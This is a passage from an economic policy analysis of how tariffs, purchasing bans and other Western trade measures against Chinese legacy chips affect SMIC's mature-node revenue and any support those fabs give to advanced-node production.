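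The opposite argument is that mature expansion takes money advanced fabs could have used. SMIC has committed more to mature fabs than to advanced ones. The subsidiaries for its four large mature projects have registered capital of $17.9 billion, of which SMIC's share is $12.9 billion. Its commitment to SMIC South is about $6.2 billion, if it paid face value for its original stake. Estimated losses at three of the four mature subsidiaries add to the cost of mature expansion.

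Money from mature fabs matters only if SMIC South was short of funds, and there is little sign that it was. SMIC had billions of dollars in the bank and could borrow at under 2%. TrendForce attributes the shortage of capacity at 14nm and below to limits on equipment. If SMIC had cancelled its Tianjin fab, it could not have used the savings to buy EUV scanners, and some of the money would probably have stayed on deposit.

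The same point weakens the cross-subsidy argument, which also depends on money being scarce. If equipment limits advanced capacity, extra profit from mature chips does not increase it.

Money could become scarce if Chinese toolmakers supply more of what an advanced fab needs. Suppose 7nm capacity costs $200 million for every 1,000 wafers a month. Raising China's advanced output from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers a month would cost $16 billion, or five years of SMIC's operating cash flow at the 2025 rate. The state could still pay, but SMIC's own cash would matter much more than it does now.

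In that case, the age of the mature fabs would be decisive. SMIC North can contribute now because it bought much of its equipment about a decade ago. The etcher in the earlier example took almost six years to recover its cost. At that pace, a fab equipped between 2023 and 2026 would not produce spare cash until 2029 to 2032, though higher prices like those of 2026 would shorten the wait. Until then, SMIC's new mature fabs will compete for money with any advanced fabs China can equip.

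## Tariffs, purchasing bans and other trade measures against Chinese legacy chips

Western trade measures could reduce how much China's mature fabs help advanced production by taking away their customers. The fabs would then make fewer wafers, earn less cash and buy fewer machines. By December 2026 the measures had had little such effect. The newest American tariff on Chinese chips is 0% until June 2027, and the federal purchasing ban does not begin until the end of 2027. Most Chinese legacy chips reach American buyers inside finished goods, to which a chip tariff does not apply. SMIC also makes nine-tenths of its sales to Chinese customers.

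### The Section 301 case

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) impose tariffs on a country whose policies are unreasonable or discriminatory and burden American commerce. On 23 December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, USTR opened a Section 301 case on China's efforts to dominate the chip industry. The case focused on legacy chips and their use in critical industries such as defence, cars and medical devices, according to the Congressional Research Service. China declined to hold consultations.

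A year later to the day, USTR's *Notice of Action* (2025) found that the Chinese state controls chip companies so closely that following its industrial plans is "effectively mandatory". USTR counted more than 100 central and local plans over 25 years, with 170 numerical targets. The last published targets for market share were 56% of international sales and 80% of domestic sales, which Chinese companies could reach only by displacing foreign rivals. USTR also found that dependence on Chinese chips would give China a means of coercion, and cited China's export restrictions on gallium and germanium as a precedent.

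The remedy was a new tariff of 0%, which will rise on 23 June 2027 to a rate that USTR must announce at least 30 days beforehand. Importers will pay any increase on top of an existing 50% tariff on Chinese chips, which dates from a 2018 case about technology transfer. That older tariff began at 25% and doubled in January 2025. Law360's *USTR Keeps China Tariffs After Industry Push For Extension* reports that in October 2026 USTR continued tariffs from Trump's first term on about $50 billion of Chinese goods. These almost certainly include the chip tariff, because chips were on the second of the two lists that made up the $50 billion.

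USTR generally has to finish a Section 301 case within 12 months. By formally imposing a 0% tariff, it met the deadline and kept the power to raise the rate without opening a new case. The accounting firm EY (2025) thought USTR chose 0% to avoid upsetting the trade truce that the United States and China had just reached.

The tariff covers 18 customs categories, including processors, memories, amplifiers, diodes, transistors and wafers. Customs codes classify chips by function, so none of the categories refers to a process node. Importers would pay the same rate on a 7nm processor from SMIC as on a 180nm amplifier. In practice the tariff mainly affects legacy chips because China exports few advanced logic chips.

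### The truce and the wider tariff on Chinese goods

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed the trade truce in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, and it was due to end on 10 November 2026. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced an extension to 10 January 2027, according to ChinaTechNews's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). Bessent said the two sides were exploring a bigger deal but did not promise one by the new deadline. The two countries had also agreed to discuss tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026).

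China then extended its suspension of a 24% tariff on American goods for two months but kept a further 10% tariff, according to DIGITIMES's *China extends 24% US tariff suspension* (2026). The US Commerce Department also extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule, which covers companies at least half-owned by a company on the Entity List. That suspension now also ends on 10 January, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026). Trade bargaining has therefore weakened an equipment control that matters more for advanced production than a chip tariff does.

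The June 2027 date for the chip tariff has not changed, but USTR has since proposed a much broader tariff. On 25 November USTR (2026) ruled that excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies burdens American commerce. It had opened the investigation in March, less than three weeks after the Supreme Court struck down many of President Trump's earlier tariffs. *USTR Launches Broad Section 301 Investigations Regarding Excess Capacity in Manufacturing Sectors* (Crosswy, Ringel and Kagan, 2026) lists semiconductors among the sectors USTR named.

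The proposed US tariff on most Chinese goods would be up to 20%, or 40% if the truce collapses, according to the Reuters report *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (The Korea Times, 2026). An existing duty over forced labour would count towards the 20%, while the tariff on some goods would be no more than 10% and others would be exempt, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026). It is unclear which group includes chips. If the full 20% were added to the existing 50% tariff on chips, the total would be 70%. The new tariffs cannot take effect until after a hearing on 25 January, two weeks after the truce is due to end. China's foreign ministry called overcapacity "a false issue" but did not threaten retaliation.

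The proposal would also tax finished goods that contain Chinese chips, but it gives their makers no reason to switch to non-Chinese chips. The duty on a washing machine from China would be the same whether its microcontroller was Chinese or American. Its maker could save money by moving assembly to Thailand, where the proposed rate is 18% and the first-term China tariffs don't apply, while still using the Chinese microcontroller.

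### The national security tariff on chips

The United States also has a chip tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security, but it doesn't affect legacy chips. Introduced in January 2026 at 25%, the tariff covers three customs categories, and only logic chips within certain ranges of performance and memory bandwidth. Legacy chips fall far below the performance thresholds. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) describes these limits as a way of taxing AI processors without taxing laptops. The tariff also has seven exemptions, including one for chips going to American data centres.

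The January proclamation raised the possibility of broader tariffs on all semiconductors, chipmaking equipment and products that contain chips. A Commerce Department report due on 1 July was meant to inform the next step, but the department had not published it by late August. That month, *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers*, from Tom's Hardware, relayed a report that the tariffs might next extend to finished electronics. In September, according to Ma's *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration was working on a "targeted" policy that would give relief to companies manufacturing in the United States and charge those producing elsewhere.

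A tariff on all foreign legacy chips would favour American production, but it would raise the price of Taiwanese and European chips along with Chinese ones. A buyer who couldn't find an American supplier would therefore have little new reason to leave a Chinese foundry.

### Why a tariff on bare chips misses most of them

A Chinese foundry usually sends its finished wafers to a packaging company, which cuts them up and seals the chips in plastic. Other factories solder the chips to circuit boards and put the boards in devices. If a device goes to the United States, customs officers charge the tariff rate for that type of device, such as a thermostat or a television, regardless of the chips inside. Rhodium Group argues that a tariff on the chip alone therefore does little to discourage American companies from using cheap Chinese chips.

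Even a bare chip can avoid the tariff legally. American customs officials have generally treated a chip as a product of the country where it was packaged, not the country where the wafer was made. A chip made by SMIC and packaged in Malaysia would normally enter as Malaysian, while a diode made in Germany and packaged in China would enter as Chinese.

The tariff rate is a smaller problem. The Bureau of Industry and Security found a median discount of 10% at Chinese-owned foundries, which an 11% tariff would cancel. An executive described a 30% discount to CSIS, which a 43% tariff would cancel. The current tariff is 50%, so raising it in June 2027 would probably have little effect on the chips it covers and none on other chips.

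Some buyers would pay a high tariff because legacy chips are cheap. Suppose an American thermostat maker imports a million Chinese microcontrollers a year at 50 cents each. The 50% tariff costs it $250,000 a year. If redesigning and testing the thermostat with a different microcontroller costs $1 million, the company needs four years to recover the expense. It could also avoid the tariff by importing assembled circuit boards, which would move American assembly work abroad while the Chinese foundry kept its orders.

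### How much SMIC depends on American buyers

Customers in the United States provided 7.8% of SMIC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026). That is about $249 million out of $3.19 billion. Chinese customers provided 90.8%, or $2.90 billion.

| Quarter | China | United States | Rest of the world | American sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
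| Third quarter, 2025 | 86.2% | 10.8% | 3.0% | $257 million |
| Second quarter, 2026 | 90% | 8% | 2% | $240 million |
| Third quarter, 2026 | 90.8% | 7.8% | 1.4% | $249 million |

The 2025 figures come from TrendForce, and the second-quarter 2026 figures come from Global Times. The American share fell by more than a quarter in a year, but American sales in dollars hardly changed. Chinese sales grew by about $850 million, more than three times total American sales.

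The 7.8% is a poor measure of how many SMIC chips Americans use. SMIC has traditionally classified customers by where they are headquartered, so the figure includes chips for American designers that end up in phones in Shanghai. Much more importantly, it leaves out chips for Chinese designers that end up in televisions in Ohio.

Nobody publishes the share of SMIC's Chinese sales that reaches American consumers this way. The table shows how much it would matter.

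| Share of SMIC's Chinese sales that reaches the United States in finished goods | Indirect American sales per quarter | Direct and indirect sales, as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 8% |
| 5% | $145 million | 12% |
| 10% | $290 million | 17% |
| 20% | $579 million | 26% |

If more than about 9% of SMIC's Chinese revenue comes from chips that end up in the United States, its indirect American sales exceed its direct ones. The share could easily be higher for ordinary legacy chips, since the European chipmaker estimates that half of what it ships to China comes back to Western buyers. But SMIC's Chinese revenue also includes Huawei's processors, almost none of which reach the United States. It seems reasonable to guess that direct and indirect American sales together make up 10–20% of SMIC's revenue.

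SMIC would lose that much only if it could not resell the capacity. It probably could, because utilisation is above 97% and a chip shortage is expected from 2027. While American sales stayed flat, the company was shifting capacity towards Chinese customers because their orders were growing faster. Losing American buyers would hurt much more in a slump like that of early 2023, when almost a third of SMIC's capacity stood idle.

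### The federal purchasing ban

Unlike a chip tariff, Section 5949 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2023 covers chips inside finished goods. From December 2027, federal agencies may not buy products or services that include chips from SMIC, CXMT or YMTC. For critical systems, such as those used in defence and intelligence, the ban extends down the supply chain to the parts that suppliers use in their products. Officials can add other Chinese chipmakers, but the law does not name Hua Hong or Nexchip.

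The five-year delay gave contractors time to find other suppliers. Rhodium Group notes that Congress could bring the date forward or extend the ban to companies that use Chinese chips in their own operations. The current law allows a contractor to sell the government a compliant server while using equipment with SMIC chips in its own offices.

The federal government buys only a small part of the electronics sold in the United States, so the direct loss to Chinese foundries from a federal purchasing ban should be modest. The indirect loss could be larger, because a company that sells the same router to agencies and households may remove SMIC's chips from every unit. Using a slightly more expensive chip costs less than designing and stocking two versions. This is more likely to happen with routers and servers than with toys or kitchen appliances, which agencies rarely buy.

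Enforcement relies mainly on suppliers' declarations. A device maker often knows which company designed a chip but not which foundry made it, because the marking on the package normally gives only the designer's name. If a product contains 500 chips and its maker can trace 99% of them, the maker still doesn't know which foundry made the other five.

### Europe, Nexperia and China's retaliation

In 2024 the European Commission surveyed companies about their use of legacy chips and their dependence on China, after a similar American survey. That April, the EU and the United States said they might develop joint measures against market distortions. Rhodium Group suggested that such surveys could lead to limits on the share of chips a country buys from China, like those in the EU's law on critical raw materials. By late 2025 the survey had not led to an EU tariff or purchasing ban on Chinese legacy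 chips. European chipmakers were divided, because those with their own fabs wanted protection from Chinese competitors, while those that used foundries benefited from low prices. Germany and the Netherlands also feared losing sales in China.

The most forceful European action was the Dutch government's intervention in Nexperia, a chipmaker owned by the Chinese electronics group Wingtech. Nexperia makes cheap diodes and transistors in very large numbers, mostly at fabs in Hamburg and Manchester, and packages about 70% of them in Dongguan, in southern China. The United States put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, and on 29 September 2025 the new Affiliates Rule extended those restrictions to Nexperia. The next day the Dutch government invoked a 1952 emergency law to give itself the power to block Nexperia's decisions, saying it feared that managers would move technology and production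 out of Europe. A Dutch court soon suspended the company's Chinese chief executive.

China responded on 4 October by banning exports from the Dongguan plant. Nexperia's chips cost a few cents each, but carmakers had already designed and approved vehicles that used them. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico, and other carmakers warned of shutdowns. After the Busan meeting, China began granting exemptions for civilian use, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November.

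Nexperia remained split. Its European managers had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, and the Chinese side reportedly lined up Chinese wafer suppliers for 2026. The Dutch government had acted to protect European supply, but its action caused a shortage and brought new orders to Chinese mature fabs. The case also shows that counting fabs understates dependence on China, because China could stop the supply of chips made in Germany and Britain.

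China has also used trade law against American legacy chips. In September 2025 it opened an anti-dumping investigation into American analogue chips made at 40nm and above, the main business of companies such as Texas Instruments. The White House said after the Busan meeting that China would end its investigations of American chip companies. Duties would have given Chinese buyers another reason to switch to domestic foundries, so retaliation can replace some of the sales those foundries lose to Western tariffs.

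### Comparing the remedies

Rhodium Group set out most of the options in 2024. It considered national security trade sanctions the most likely because they are quicker and easier to defend in court than an ordinary anti-dumping case. Such a case takes 12 to 18 months and requires proof both of dumping or subsidies and of injury to American industry.

| Measure | Chinese chips affected | Who pays | Main practical problem |
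|---|---|---|---|
| Tariff on bare chips | Those imported separately | American chip buyers | Packaging abroad changes a chip's origin |
| Tariff on chips inside goods | Potentially all that enter the country | Importers and consumers | Importers must trace every chip |
| Disclosure of origin | All, but with no direct penalty | Manufacturers | Suppliers may not know or tell the truth |
| Federal purchasing ban | Those in goods sold to agencies | Contractors and taxpayers | Officials depend on declarations |
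| Subsidies for other producers | None directly | Taxpayers | New fabs take years and may still cost more to run |

A tariff on chips inside finished goods, often called a component tariff, covers the most trade, but its effect depends on how officials calculate it. If a $400 television contains $5 of Chinese legacy chips, a 50% tariff on the chips' value adds $2.50, or 0.6% of the price, and many manufacturers would pay it. A 10% tariff on any television that contains a Chinese chip adds $40, eight times what the chips are worth. Nearly every manufacturer would replace the chips if it could find others. During a shortage it might not be able to, in which case consumers would pay the $40.

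The second design also creates a strong incentive to cheat. A customs officer can't see who made a chip, and proving it may require a laboratory to open the package and examine the die. The Congressional Research Service lists a tariff on embedded Chinese chips among the options for Congress, but notes that other US tariff actions have exempted electronics. The exemptions suggest governments are reluctant to make phones and computers more expensive.

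Requiring manufacturers to disclose where their chips come from would be a sensible first step, because component tariffs and purchasing bans both depend on that information. Disclosure costs much less than a tariff if companies gather the data once and share it along the supply chain. On its own, it would change few purchasing decisions, because someone buying a thermostat is unlikely to care which foundry made its microcontroller.

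Buyers who give up Chinese chips need other suppliers, and only subsidies address that need. But the sums are small. Congress set aside about $10 billion of the CHIPS Act's $39 billion in manufacturing subsidies for legacy chips, and the Commerce Department had awarded $1.7 billion of it by the time of Rhodium's analysis. Nexchip's planned fab would cost about $5 billion and produce 55,000 wafers a month. At that rate, the full $10 billion would pay for 110,000 wafers a month, or about 6% of the mature capacity that Chinese companies were then planning to add. Private investors would contribute too, but American fabs cost more to build than Chinese ones.

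The Commerce Department can also restrict Chinese technology in products that pose a cyber risk, as it has done with internet-connected cars. Rhodium Group expects such security rules to appeal to officials, who would not have to make difficult economic arguments about harm. The rules suit chips that handle data or communications better than power transistors, which are hard for hackers to exploit.

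American researchers disagree about tariffs on China but largely agree that allies are important. In *Section 301 Tariffs and China*, a critique for CSIS, Kennedy and Reade (2026) argue that the new tariffs face legal hurdles, have not achieved their intended economic results and make it harder for the United States and its allies to act together. In *USTR's Overcapacity Findings*, also for CSIS, Gundermann (2026) concludes that the November proposals would hurt efforts to solve global excess capacity.

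*Public Comments Submitted in Response to USTR Initiation of Section 301 Investigations* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, supports tariffs on China but calls for a binding agreement among partner countries to accompany them. For legacy chips, members would restrict government purchases of Chinese products, adopt common tariffs that favour one another's chips, and share information about their subsidies. Kilcrease, a co-author of the comments, told a USTR hearing that partners would need the incentive of low or no American tariffs on critical goods to join.

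USTR's November proposal would do nearly the opposite by putting tariffs of up to 15% on goods from Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the EU, which have most of the mature capacity outside China. Excluding the older tariffs on China, their rate and China's would differ by only five percentage points. CNAS's plan has a better chance of moving orders away from Chinese foundries because it would cover a much larger market, but it would require the United States to give up tariffs the administration has just proposed.

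### What the measures do to each route

Losing American customers would have little effect on SMIC's production experience. In the earlier example of a foundry with 5 million mature and 0.5 million advanced wafers, removing 8% of the mature wafers would raise its advanced-node cost by only 1.3% at a carry-over of 0.1. A new tariff would raise that cost by even less, because a tariff can reduce future production but not what engineers have already learned.

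If a tariff slowed mature-node expansion, fewer graduates would gain experience, but SMIC could also move some integration engineers from new power and display processes to advanced ones. In the short term, the tariff might help advanced production by reducing competition for experienced staff.

Of the ways mature-node production supports advanced nodes, the cash it brings in is the most exposed to trade measures. SMIC's direct American sales are worth about $1 billion a year. If it lost them all and the capacity stood idle, it would save on materials and some other expenses, but it would already have paid for the machines. Its gross margin and depreciation together suggest that it would lose roughly $0.7 billion in cash a year. Operations brought in $3.21 billion in the first half of 2026, so at that rate the loss would be a little over a tenth of its operating cash flow. Losing indirect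 sales as well could double the loss. But SMIC South's expansion relied heavily on state funds, and equipment limits advanced capacity more than money does, so even the larger loss might not delay advanced production at all.

Smaller mature-node foundries have less protection. For example, a fall in orders from makers of exported screens could delay Nexchip's next fab, which would slow the mature-node expansion without directly affecting an advanced-node producer.

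Chinese toolmakers would lose sales if foundries cancelled new fabs. A broad allied agreement might cause such cancellations, especially if members also restricted investment in Chinese mature production, as CNAS proposes. Existing measures are too weak to do this, and the reported requirement for 50% Chinese equipment gives Chinese toolmakers a large share of orders from any fabs that are still built. The threat of trade restrictions may even help them by giving Chinese officials and chip buyers more reason to pursue self-sufficiency.

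None of the tariffs or purchasing bans limits the foreign equipment that Chinese fabs can buy; only export controls do. The 18 categories in the Section 301 tariff do not include chipmaking machines, and a tariff on Chinese machines would not stop Dutch scanners from being sold to China.

### Whether governments aim to slow advanced chips

USTR's official reasons for acting are lost sales and investment for American companies and the risks of depending on one country. USTR does not argue in its notice that legacy chip revenue or experience helps China make advanced chips. It has little legal reason to, since Section 301 requires harm to American commerce, not progress by a foreign competitor. The purchasing ban protects government systems, the Dutch government said it was protecting European supply and know-how, and the Commission's survey concerned dependence on China. None of these governments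 has officially justified its trade measures as a way to slow China's progress in advanced chips.

Some American politicians link China's mature-node chips to its advanced-node capability. The House Select Committee on the CCP wants to restrict equipment for mature fabs, partly to keep it out of advanced ones, but its proposal is for export controls rather than tariffs or purchasing bans. The Congressional Research Service reports policymakers' warnings that China's chip policies could undermine American technological leadership and support military advances. It also says that China could use its position in mature chips to "advance capabilities", and cites several unnamed experts who estimate that up to 80% of the technology overlaps between one node and the next.

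The 80% figure is the closest the tariff debate comes to an argument that legacy chips are a stepping stone to advanced ones, but that argument is weaker than it sounds. Going from 28nm to 7nm takes about four steps, through 20nm, 14nm and 10nm. If each process shared 80% of its technology with the previous one, and the losses accumulated, a 7nm process would share about 41% with a 28nm one. The 80% is also a maximum, and the change from flat to fin-shaped transistors comes early in the sequence.
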